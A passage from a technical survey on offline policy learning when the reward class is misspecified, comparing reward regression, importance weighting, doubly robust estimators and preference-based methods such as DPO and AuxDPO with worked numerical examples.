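without knowing ε. Dividing by T gives a statistical term that vanishes and a floor of ε · √d per decision, which matches the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues. Here ε is weaker than ε_inf. It averages the squared error over the situations that actually occur, though it still takes the worst action in each.

With K separate actions, the floor is of order ε · √K. If a log contains all K actions equally often, its coverage coefficient is at most K, so this floor is the online counterpart of √C · ε_inf. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) proves a matching lower bound for algorithms that choose actions using functions in the class.

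Following a good policy can produce data that leads the learner to a worse one. In one example, each decision comes with a number x between 0 and 1. Action 1 earns 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always earns 0.5. The learner fits a straight line to the rewards of each action. If it tries action 1 equally often at every x, the best line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5 and leads to the best policy. But that policy takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, where its reward is always 1. A line fitted to those records is flat at 1, so the learner then takes action 1 everywhere and earns an average of 0.25 less per decision than under the best policy. In simulations of an algorithm that assumes the true reward lies in its function class, average regret fell at first and then rose again, as individual runs switched between good and bad policies.

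Learning from a fixed log of an excellent policy can therefore be worse than learning from a log of a random policy. Regression fails on the best policy's log even though that log covers the policy perfectly, with C = 1. Pessimism with a vanishing margin also fails, because with enough data only the flat line remains in the set. Krishnamurthy and colleagues protect their online algorithm by monitoring its rewards and returning to an earlier policy if the rewards drop too far. Someone who has only a log can't see such a drop until after they deploy the policy.

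Misspecification can cost much less when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* studies the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference. The best policy for this objective takes each action with probability proportional to

(reference probability) · exp(η · reward)

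For one-step problems, the regret is at most of order

η · ( d · log(|R| · T/δ) + T · ε_inf² )

where d now measures the complexity of the class. The floor per decision is η · ε_inf², so halving the misspecification level divides it by four. With η = 1 and ε_inf = 0.02, it is 0.0004. The quadratic form arises because a small reward error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and near the optimum of a smooth objective a small shift costs very little. As the penalty weakens, η grows and the advantage shrinks. At η = 1/ε_inf the floor is ε_inf again.

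This result does not carry over directly to logged data. The algorithm adds a bonus, which includes a known value of ε_inf, to its reward estimates so that it tries actions that might be better than estimated. If it overestimates an action, it takes that action more often and collects the records that correct the estimate. With a fixed log, the overestimate remains because no new records are collected. The benchmark also differs, because the theorem compares policies on the penalised objective and not on reward alone.

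The penalty helps with logged data if the logging policy is also the reference. When predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new policy can take an action at most e^η times as often as the logging policy does, so C is at most e^η. The squared error can then be up to C · ε_inf², which suggests a floor of about η · e^η · ε_inf². This floor is still quadratic in ε_inf, but it includes the amplification factor e^η, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and 148 at η = 5.

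On the two-banner log, a learner that relies on f2 with η = 1 shows B to 1.2% of visitors instead of 1%, which does almost no harm. With η = 25, it shows B to 54% of visitors and loses about 0.16 clicks per visitor compared with always showing A.

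## Choosing a method when the class may be wrong

Even disagreement-based regression needs the class to contain a function that is accurate everywhere. An analyst who doubts that it does can instead rely on the logging probabilities, which many systems record exactly. Importance weighting uses only these probabilities and the logged rewards. Other methods combine the probabilities with a fitted reward function, or use them to decide where that function must be accurate.

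### Importance weighting over a policy class

Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by the ratio between the new policy's probability of taking the logged action and the logging policy's:

V_w(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i) ] · r_i

This estimate is correct on average if π takes only actions that μ sometimes takes. In situation x, action a enters the log with probability μ(a | x) and then contributes π(a | x)/μ(a | x) times its reward. The two μ's cancel, leaving π(a | x) · r*(x, a), without any assumption about the reward class.

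For the policy that always shows B, each logged showing of B has weight 100 and each showing of A has weight 0. With 20 clicks on B in 10,000 records, the estimate is 100 × 20/10,000 = 0.2. Its standard error is about 0.045, compared with about 0.005 for "always A". The true gap of 0.3 is therefore more than six standard errors, so a learner that compares the two policies this way will almost certainly keep A. Regression over the functions f1 and f2 from the previous section picked the wrong one 56% of the time on a log of the same size.

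To learn a policy, the analyst chooses a policy class Π and returns the member with the highest estimate. Its shortfall against the best policy in Π is, with constants set to one, at most about

√( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where C bounds the coverage coefficient of every policy in Π. The weights average one and never exceed C, so their average square is at most C. Jiang and Xie use this fact to keep the variance proportional to C instead of C². The bound has the same form as the one for reward regression, with policies in place of reward functions. If Π consists of the greedy policies for the functions in R, it is no larger than R, so weighting needs about as many records as regression would need with a correct class.

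A wrong reward class can still induce a good policy class. In the straight-line example of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the best policy takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, but regression on data logged by that policy led to taking action 1 everywhere. Importance weighting on the same log keeps the best policy. It estimates that policy's value correctly at 0.75 and the value of "always action 1" at only 0.5, because the records below x = 0.5 contain action 2 and get weight zero in the second estimate. The log doesn't cover "always action 1" below x = 0.5, but rewards here are never negative, so counting the missing actions as zero can only lower the estimate.

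However, weighting cannot extrapolate to actions missing from the log. In the dose example, an analyst using a linear reward class could predict the effect of three pills from a log of one- and two-pill doses, but weighting has no three-pill records to reweight. Its guarantee is also only relative to the best policy in Π.

The logging probabilities may be unavailable too. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes advertising systems in which logging is deterministic, probabilities are missing, or several unobserved stages alter the outcome. It uses reward regression instead, and warns that if the regression's error differs between candidate policies, it can distort their ranking. When logging was random but nobody saved the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by predicting the logged action from the situation. Any errors in these estimates also make the weights wrong. Estimating banner B's probability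 as 0.02 instead of 0.01 would halve its estimated value to 0.1.

The weights for a policy should average about one, which is simple to check. If the site happened to show B 120 times in 10,000 visits, the average weight for "always B" would be 1.2 and the estimate would tend to be 20% too high. The self-normalised version, which *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses, removes this error by dividing by the total weight. For "always B" it gives B's average click rate, with a standard error of 0.04.

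### Limiting the weights

Suppose the site also shows a third banner once in 10,000 visits, and a tenth of the visitors who see it click on it. In about 10% of logs with 10,000 records, the banner gets at least one click. Each click has weight 10,000, so the estimated value of always showing the banner is then at least 1, twice that of A. The more policies a learner compares, the more likely it is that chance inflates the estimate for one of them in this way.

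Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a constant γ to each logging probability:

V_γ(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ π(a_i | x_i) / (μ(a_i | x_i) + γ) ] · r_i

With γ = 0.02, a click on the third banner adds only about 0.005 to the estimate. When rewards are non-negative, γ can only lower estimates, and it lowers them most for rarely logged actions. The estimator is therefore pessimistic without a separate penalty.

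The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately, because a single record can push the estimate far up but never below zero. Write L for log(2|Π|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies both

V_γ(π) − V(π) ≤ L/(2γn)

V(π) − V_γ(π) ≤ L/(2γn) + 2γ · C_γ(π)

where C_γ(π) is the average over situations of Σ_a π(a | x) · r*(x, a)/(μ(a | x) + γ). The first bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers π. Applying it to the learned policy π̂, and the second to any other policy π in Π, gives

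V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ L/(γn) + 2γ · C_γ(π)

On the two-banner log with δ = 0.05, setting γ to √(L/n) gives γ = 0.021 and a shortfall of at most 0.042 against "always A". Choosing B would give a shortfall of 0.3, so the theorem guarantees that the learner chooses A.

If B's true click rate were 0.9, the average estimate for B on this log would be only 0.29, and the learner would wrongly stay with A. But γ shrinks as the log grows, and B's average estimate overtakes A's at about 66,000 records. The pessimistic reward learner in the previous section, whose margin allowed for misspecification, stayed with A however large the log grew.

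Wang and colleagues' guarantee for an earlier method became useless if any action had a logging probability near zero in any situation. Gabbianelli and colleagues compared that method with their own on a letter-recognition task with 26 actions, where some logging probabilities were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The earlier method needed very careful tuning, while theirs worked well for most values of γ. Clipping, which replaces the logging probability μ with γ wherever μ is smaller, did almost as well, although they knew of no comparable guarantee for it.

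A PAC-Bayesian bound covers infinite policy classes. It applies to learners that return a probability distribution over policies. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over Π before seeing the data, and the KL divergence between the comparison distribution and the prior replaces log|Π| in the bound. With a uniform prior over a finite class, the divergence for a single policy is exactly log|Π|.

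Another way to limit the weights is to raise μ to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, the weight of B falls from 100 to 10. Earlier comparisons usually paired each type of weight with a different penalty, so it was unclear whether the weight or the penalty made the difference. In *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) derive one bound and one learning rule for all these types of weight, and find that the standard ways of limiting weights work well. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) instead computes a sharper lower confidence bound from each policy's weighted rewards.

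### Correcting a reward model with the logged rewards

A doubly robust estimator starts from a reward model's prediction and uses importance weighting to correct it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, average the following quantity over the log:

f̂(x_i, π) + [ π(a_i | x_i) / μ̂(a_i | x_i) ] · ( r_i − f̂(x_i, a_i) )

Here f̂(x, π) is the average prediction over the actions that π takes in situation x, and μ̂ is the recorded or estimated logging probability.

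To see why one correct ingredient is enough, let ρ = μ/μ̂, which is 1 when the logging probability is correct. For each action that π takes, the expected contribution is

f̂ + ρ · (r* − f̂) = r* + (1 − ρ) · (f̂ − r*)

The bias is therefore the average of (1 − ρ) · (f̂ − r*) under π. It is zero if either the logging probabilities are correct or f̂ equals r*, however wrong the other is. When both are slightly wrong, the two errors multiply. Suppose the analyst believes that the site showed B 2% of the time, when it actually showed B 1% of the time, and uses f1, which overestimates B by 0.05. The average estimate for B is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. Weighting alone would give 0.1, and f1 alone would give 0.25.

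If the probabilities are correct, the correction removes even f2's bias. f2 predicts 0.69 for B, but if 20 of 100 visitors clicked, the correction is 100 × (20 − 69)/10,000 = −0.49, and the estimate returns to 0.2. A bad model still adds noise. The standard error for B is 0.040 with f1 and 0.063 with f2, compared with 0.045 for weighting without a model. Even a perfect model would leave a standard error of 0.040, because the clicks themselves are random.

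The proof treats f̂ as fixed before the log is seen, so the analyst should fit the model on one part of the log and calculate the correction on another. If both steps use the same data and the model is a network large enough to fit every logged reward exactly, all the corrections are zero and the doubly robust estimate is the same as that of ordinary regression, as Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020) show in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the log, fitting a model on each part and using each model to calculate corrections on the other part.

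Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on nine classification datasets with between 214 and 20,000 examples. They treated each label as an action and, for each example, revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. A linear reward model was badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. To learn a policy, they filled in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions, corrected its prediction for the revealed label using the actual outcome, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. These classifiers made substantially fewer errors than those trained with weighting alone.

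### Reweighting the regression

Some applications need a reward function, for example to train a policy against it. Reweighted regression finds one by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i [ π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i) ] · (f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)²

With unlimited data, this weighted regression selects the function in R with the smallest average squared error under π. If some function in R is within ε_inf of r* wherever π acts, that error is at most ε_inf², without the factor C that appears in the bound for ordinary regression. With limited data, however, the fit is noisier because a few heavily weighted records may determine it.

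The analyst also has to know π in advance. On the two-banner log, reweighting towards "always B" favours f1, whose squared error there is 0.0025, compared with 0.24 for f2. Reweighting towards "always A" favours f2, which is exact on A but ranks B first. A learner that alternates between refitting the function and switching to the banner that function ranks highest will therefore go back and forth forever. Reweighting towards an even split avoids this cycle, because f2's average squared error is then 0.12, far above f1's.

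Language models trained against a reward model fitted to human comparisons have a similar problem. As training continues, their answers become less like the initial model's answers, which are what people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that the true human reward generally lies outside the reward class. Under this assumption, the reward model that best fits the initial answers is usually not the best one for later answers, even with unlimited comparisons.

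They correct this by periodically retraining the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights. Each weight is the product of two probability ratios, one for each answer in the pair, so two ratios of 10 give a weight of 100. In their theorem, the reweighted model's loss for the current policy approaches the lowest loss any model in the class can achieve as the number of comparisons grows. However, the bound on the gap between the two losses grows in proportion to the largest weight.

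Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on a summarisation task, using a larger reward model instead of human judges. A one-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected method. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, reached 43.7%. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%.

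These gains reflect both reweighting and a change to the KL penalty, which now keeps each round's policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the initial one. In single runs of each variant, standard training reached 59.6%, training with only the new penalty 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without reweighting. To limit noise in the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. In a small two-dimensional problem where they didn't shrink the weights this way, the corrected method came close to the best policy while standard training stalled. They don't claim that their method always converges to the best policy.

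### When the weights multiply

If a policy makes H decisions in a row, its weight for a logged sequence is the product of H ratios:

[ π(a_1 | s_1)/μ(a_1 | s_1) ] × … × [ π(a_H | s_H)/μ(a_H | s_H) ]

If each ratio can reach C, the product can reach C^H, and Jiang and Xie's bound on the number of sequences needed grows in proportion to C^H. They call this the curse of horizon. Their example has one state and two actions, each logged with probability 1/2. A few records of each action would be enough to work out any policy's value. But a policy that takes action 1 for 20 steps matches only about one logged sequence in a million. A log of 10,000 sequences has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case importance weighting estimates the policy's value as exactly zero.

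Self-normalised and doubly robust versions depend on the horizon in much the same way. This dependence is manageable if the new policy stays close to the logging policy. With 20 steps and ratios of at most 1.05, the product of the ratios is at most 2.7. Weighting whole sequences has an advantage over value functions because it doesn't require the recorded states to contain everything relevant to the future.

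Li cites a lower bound showing that, with enough policies and states, a learner with only a policy class needs on the order of A^H/ε² sequences in the worst case. Importance weighting on uniformly random actions nearly matches this bound, using about A^H · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² sequences. With two actions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,400 records for one decision and 1.8 billion sequences for 20. A learner that can experiment could avoid the A^H factor by trying each policy in turn, but a learner with a fixed log can't.

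Li proves that broad coverage of states doesn't guarantee efficient learning, even if the learner can restart from a well-spread distribution of states and experiment from there. Since such a learner could generate its own log, a fixed log from the same distribution can't be sufficient in general either. Li also finds an efficient algorithm for environments with complicated observations but few underlying states. The algorithm needs both these restarts and the ability to return to any state already visited.

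Realizability matters for policies too. Suppose the learner can ask an expert for the value of any action. If the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, the number of samples the learner needs grows only polynomially with log|Π|, the number of actions and the horizon. Otherwise, the learner can need a number of samples at least proportional to a measure of the policy class that may grow exponentially with the horizon.

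### Regression and weighting in experiments

In *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, London, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches using the same kinds of model. They turned four classification datasets into logs and averaged the test reward over ten simulated logs.

| Dataset | Trees, regression | Trees, weighting | Network, regression | Network, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.888 | 0.857 |
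| Fashion-MNIST | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| Scene | 0.685 | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| TMC2007-500 | 0.774 | 0.740 | 0.779 | 0.760 |

The tree columns compare XGBoost, a widely used tree-based regression method, with the weighting variant that did best overall. With trees, weighting did better on three of the four datasets. With neural networks, regression did clearly better on Covertype and TMC2007-500, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two.

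The Scene results also show how a reward model can mislead an analyst who uses it to evaluate policies. The model estimated the value of the XGBoost policy at 0.513 and that of a policy learned by weighting at 0.497. Their actual test rewards were 0.685 and 0.778, so the model ranked the worse policy higher. London and colleagues say it is hard to tell in advance when this will happen.

More data may not fix a poor reward model. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) tested methods in 100 simulated environments. Regression reached a normalised reward of 0.76 with 10,000 records, 0.83 with 100,000 and 0.84 with 500,000. A method based on smoothed importance weights reached 0.82, 0.93 and 0.96 with the same numbers of records.

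Gilotte and colleagues work on online advertising, where the click rate can vary a hundredfold between situations but usually less than twofold between a good and an average recommendation. A reward model can therefore fit the data well while learning little about which ad to show. Their method keeps only the clicked records and pairs each logged action with one drawn from the logging policy in the same situation. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and its scores rank the actions by expected reward. Like the pairwise regression of Lee and colleagues, this removes the part of the reward that depends only on the situation.

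They tested this method in a live system for choosing banner designs. With a reduced set of features, reward regression got 92% to 95% as many clicks as the full production model, while their method got 98% to 99%. A policy trained directly by importance weighting looked better than the production model on held-out records, but its live performance didn't match. They suspect the one-step assumption failed because banners slightly affected later visits.

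Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the opposite ranking for networks large enough to fit every record. Suppose every visitor is different, the logging system chooses between two actions at random, and the better action always earns 1 and the other 0.5. Each weighted reward is positive, so the estimated value rises whenever the policy gives more probability to the logged action. A policy that is flexible enough will therefore choose the logged action every time. Its estimated value is 1.5, even though no reward exceeds 1, and its true value for those visitors is 0.75. The average weight is 2 instead of 1, so the earlier check would detect the problem.

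Regression doesn't have this problem, because the true rewards fit the log whichever actions it contains. Subtracting 0.75 from every reward would also fix the example, by making the worse action's reward negative. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, in general, the subtracted number has to fall between the best action's reward and the rewards of all the others in each situation, and finding such a number is about as hard as learning the rewards.

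In their experiments, where the action in each record was chosen at random, large networks trained by weighting changed considerably when they redrew the logged actions, while those trained by regression barely changed. All their results assume that every action has at least some fixed probability of being logged. They note that weighting may do better when this assumption fails or when the model class is small and misspecified. London and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since weighting did better with trees than with networks.

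The most accurate value estimates don't always lead to the best policy. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) tested objectives on catalogues of up to a million items. The objectives that were easiest to optimise produced the best policies, even though they were very poor estimators of value. A practitioner can train with such an objective, then evaluate the resulting policy on held-out records with weighting or a doubly robust estimator.

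### Matching the method to the log

| Situation | Method to try first | What it requires | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, known logging probabilities, doubtful reward class | Importance weighting with limited weights | A policy class that contains a good policy | Average unmodified weight far from one, or a few records dominate |
| The same, with a useful reward model | Doubly robust estimation | Separate records for fitting and correcting | Large, noisy corrections |
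| Every action common in the log, very flexible model | Reward regression | Enough data for the model to generalise | Predicted values disagree with weighted estimates on held-out records |
| A reward function needed for a known target policy | Reweighted regression | Probability ratios that are not too large | The fit depends on a few records, or changes with the target |
| A few fitted reward functions, target policy unknown | Disagreement-based regression | One function that is accurate everywhere | Every function fits some part of the log badly |
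| Deterministic logging or unknown probabilities | Reward regression, with policies close to the logged one | A reward class that is accurate for the new actions | Often visible only after deployment |
| Many decisions, new policy close to the logged one | Importance weighting of whole sequences | Logging probabilities at every step | Almost all weights are near zero |
| Many decisions, new policy far from the logged one | Value functions or a model of the dynamics | Coverage, and completeness or one of its substitutes | Repeated fits diverge, or good fits give very different values |

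## Learning the reward from preference comparisons

Reward regression and importance weighting both need numerical rewards, but many logs record only which of two responses a person preferred. To learn from such choices, the analyst assumes a link function Φ, an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability:

probability of preferring a to b in situation x = Φ( r*(x, a) − r*(x, b) )

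The usual choice is the logistic function, Φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer banner A to banner B 80% of the time, the banners' latent rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 101.39 and 100. Comparisons within a situation therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant, which may differ between situations. The shop can still choose a banner for each visitor, but it can't tell which visitors are worth the most.

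Realizability now requires the class to contain a function with the same reward differences as r*. The assumed link between reward differences and choice probabilities must also be correct. Suppose people's choices follow the normal distribution function, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, but the analyst assumes the logistic link. A reward difference of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.84, which the analyst converts into a difference of 1.67. A difference of 2 gives 0.977, which the analyst converts into 3.76, more than twice 1.67. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, no three numbers reproduce all the choice probabilities under the logistic link, even though the reward class contains every possible table of rewards.

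The analyst would still rank these three responses correctly, but could misjudge a policy that raises the reward in some situations and lowers it in others. Suppose a new policy raises it by 2 in 32% of situations and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The true average change is −0.04, but the analyst would estimate +0.07 however many comparisons the log contains. Also, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their choices under any link that treats the two responses symmetrically.

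### A guarantee from comparisons alone

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a counterpart of the earlier pessimistic guarantee for a setting where people compare trajectories. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as a full course of treatment. The class R contains the true reward r*(τ), and all its functions take values between 0 and r_max. The log contains N independent pairs of trajectories, with the first in each pair drawn from a distribution μ0 and the second from μ1. The learner knows the link and, in the simplest version, the transition probabilities.

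The learner first finds r̂, the function in R under which the recorded choices are most probable. It then keeps every function that explains the choices nearly as well:

confidence set = { r in R : log-likelihood(r) ≥ log-likelihood(r̂) − ζ }

The margin ζ is a constant times log(M/δ), where M is the number of brackets needed to enclose the choice probabilities that R generates, to within 1/N. For a finite class, M is at most |R|. The learner scores each policy by its lowest lead over a reference distribution of trajectories,

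score(π) = smallest value, over r in the confidence set, of [ average r(τ) under π − average r(τ) under the reference ]

and returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. It has to subtract the reference because the comparisons contain information only about differences in reward.

The theorem measures coverage on differences too. For two trajectories, the error of a candidate r is

e_r(τ, τ′) = [ r*(τ) − r*(τ′) ] − [ r(τ) − r(τ′) ]

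and the coverage of a policy π is

D(π) = largest value, over r in R, of (average of e_r with τ from π and τ′ from the reference) / √(average of e_r² over the logged pairs)

or zero if this is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ constant · D(π) · κ · √( log(M/δ) / N )

Here κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of Φ between −r_max and r_max.

If the reference is μ1, D(π)² is at most the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under π and its probability under μ0. D(π)² therefore acts as the coverage coefficient C, and it can be much smaller than this ratio when the function class links the rewards of different trajectories, as linear classes do. If π is the reference itself, D(π) is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour that produced the second trajectory in each pair, however short the log.

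If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it builds a second confidence set for them, which requires a class that contains the true ones, as in the model-based approach. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best worst-case score is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the choices badly.

### Why strong preferences are hard to measure

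For the logistic link, κ is about 5 when r_max is 1 and about 150 when r_max is 5. The required number of comparisons grows with κ², which is about 26 in the first case and 22,600 in the second. In the earlier example with a million functions, a target shortfall of 0.1 and coverage of 10, the learner needed about 17,000 numerical rewards. With D(π)² = 10, it would need about 435,000 comparisons at r_max = 1 and 380 million at r_max = 5. Even if the larger range justifies a shortfall of 0.5, the learner would still need about 15 million.

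These numbers are large because the link flattens as the reward difference grows. Reward differences of 5 and 6 give choice probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, so a tiny error in the probability implies a large error in the reward. The theorem treats every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the link, so it may be far too pessimistic for a log of closely matched pairs.

Long episodes make the problem worse. If each of H steps can earn up to 1, r_max is H and κ grows roughly as e^H. Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth in a second version, where people compare single actions by the best total reward obtainable after each one. The function class must then contain the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. Advantages can stay small even when total rewards are large. If the best action is always better than the others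 by at least a fixed gap, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows only as 1/ε. But the analyst has to assume that people can judge how well an episode would go if every later action were optimal.

### Where the proof needs the true reward

The proof first shows that no candidate is likely to fit the choices much better than r*. For a fixed candidate r, it divides the probability of the recorded choices under r by their probability under r*. If r* and the link generated the choices, this ratio has mean 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Extending this argument to all the brackets shows that the log-likelihood of r̂ exceeds that of r* by at most ζ. This step requires the right link, but it would hold even if r* were outside R.

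As with numerical rewards, realizability keeps r* in the confidence set and ensures that r̂ fits the data at least as well as r*. Every function in the set therefore predicts the true choice probabilities with an average squared error of order log(M/δ)/N. Dividing by the slope of the link function turns this into a bound on the error in reward differences, which introduces κ.

If r* is outside R, the log-likelihood of r̂ can be lower than that of r* by an amount proportional to N. The prediction error then may not shrink as the log grows, and the scores may overestimate the values of the policies they are supposed to bound from below. A change of policy can amplify the error, as with numerical rewards. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) weakens the assumption slightly, requiring that for any distribution of states and actions, some function in the class has an average squared error below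 a fixed level.

Zhan and colleagues show that a correct class is not enough if the log covers only individual steps. Suppose an episode has two steps, and every logged trajectory takes action 1 at one step and action 2 at the other, with both orders equally likely. The class contains two reward functions, one of which is r*. One gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 at both steps, and the other reverses these rewards. Each action makes up half the log at each step, but every logged trajectory earns a total of 1 under both functions. Either trajectory in a comparison is therefore equally likely to be preferred, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which function is r*.

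No number of comparisons would show whether to take action 1 twice or action 2 twice. Any policy loses at least 1 of a possible reward of 2 in at least one of the cases. A single record showing the reward for each step would have been enough to tell which action to take.

### DPO turns the policy class into a reward class

The second stage of the usual two-stage method maximises the average fitted reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. If the policy class contains every possible policy, the best one for a reward function r has the same exponential form as before, with 1/β in place of η:

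π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp( r(x, a)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β · log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to x, so it cancels when two of them are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to avoid training a separate reward model. It treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implicit reward and chooses the policy whose implicit reward makes the recorded choices most probable.

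DPO therefore still searches a reward class, namely the implicit rewards of all policies in the policy class Π. Realizability means that one of these rewards equals r* up to a constant that can differ between situations, or equivalently that Π contains the optimal policy for the penalised objective. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that Π contains this optimal policy for every bounded reward function, and point out that even deriving the DPO loss requires the assumption.

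They also cite a guarantee for DPO whose shortfall is of order

√( C_max · R_max² · e^(4·R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / N )

where R_max is the largest reward and C_max measures coverage for the worst-covered policy in Π. Unlike the pessimistic guarantee of Zhan and colleagues, this bound requires all-policy coverage. The exponential factor is about 55 for R_max = 1 and 485 million for R_max = 5. Viano and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence disappears if each record also includes an accurate rating of how much better the preferred response is. One of their methods adds the squared error between this rating and the difference in implicit rewards to the DPO loss, which amounts to reward regression on differences. Ratings make strong preferences easier to measure, but the policy class still has to contain the optimal policy.

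### Three responses and a policy with one parameter

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible reward functions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when r* lies outside that part. With unlimited data, it picks the implicit reward that minimises

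Σ over pairs (a, b) of n(a, b) · KL( true choice probabilities, choice probabilities under the implicit reward )

where n(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b. If the class contains r*, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO accepts large errors on rarely compared pairs to fit common pairs better.

In their example, there is one prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3. Up to a common shift, the implicit rewards are (w, −w, 0), where w = βθ. Each pair of responses favours a different w:

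| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of w that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses 1 and 3 | 1 | w | 1 |
| Responses 1 and 2 | −1 | 2w | −0.5 |
| Responses 2 and 3 | 2 | −w | −2 |

Suppose 90% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs makes up 5%. DPO then converges to w ≈ 0.60. With β = 1, the policy gives response 1, the second best, a probability of 0.54, while the probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.16. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.87. If each pair were compared equally often, w would be about −0.43 and the average reward would rise to 2.17.

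The comparisons are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the optimisation reaches the exact minimum, and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, so the failure doesn't come from noise, bad optimisation or poor coverage. A two-stage learner whose reward class contains every possible table would recover the true reward differences from the same comparisons. Optimising the same one-parameter policy against that reward gives θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 2.42.

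### Auxiliary variables that restore the missing rewards

Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, adds to DPO the parts of the reward that the policy can't express. In the example, changing θ near zero mainly moves probability between responses 1 and 2, so the best direction to change θ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount u to both rewards, or any amount v to response 3's reward, doesn't affect that direction. AuxDPO lets u and v vary during training, so the fitted rewards become (w + u, −w + u, v), which equal (2, 3, 1) when w = −0.5, u = 2.5 and v = 1. This solution no longer depends on how often people compared each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

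The learner then discards u and v and keeps the policy with θ = w/β. With β = 1, θ is −0.5 and the average reward is 2.20, which is better than the reference policy but below the two-stage result of 2.42. The gap remains because the argument relies on an approximation near the reference policy, which improves as β grows. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the two-stage value of −0.053.

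For language models, AuxDPO gives each logged response its own auxiliary variable and penalises combinations that would change the two-stage optimum. The theorem assumes an exact constraint and unlimited data. In practice, a network may have far more parameters than the log has responses, and then setting every auxiliary variable to zero may be the only way to avoid the penalty completely. An infinitely strong penalty would then make AuxDPO the same as DPO, so its benefit depends on a moderate penalty, which the theorem does not cover.

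Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on one preference dataset and tested it on another, RewardBench 2, which contains prompts with preferred and rejected responses. They measured accuracy as how often the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. Relative to the base model, accuracy rose by 14% with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. For the smallest model, accuracy fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all the comparisons, though another variant, IPO, beat it in one.

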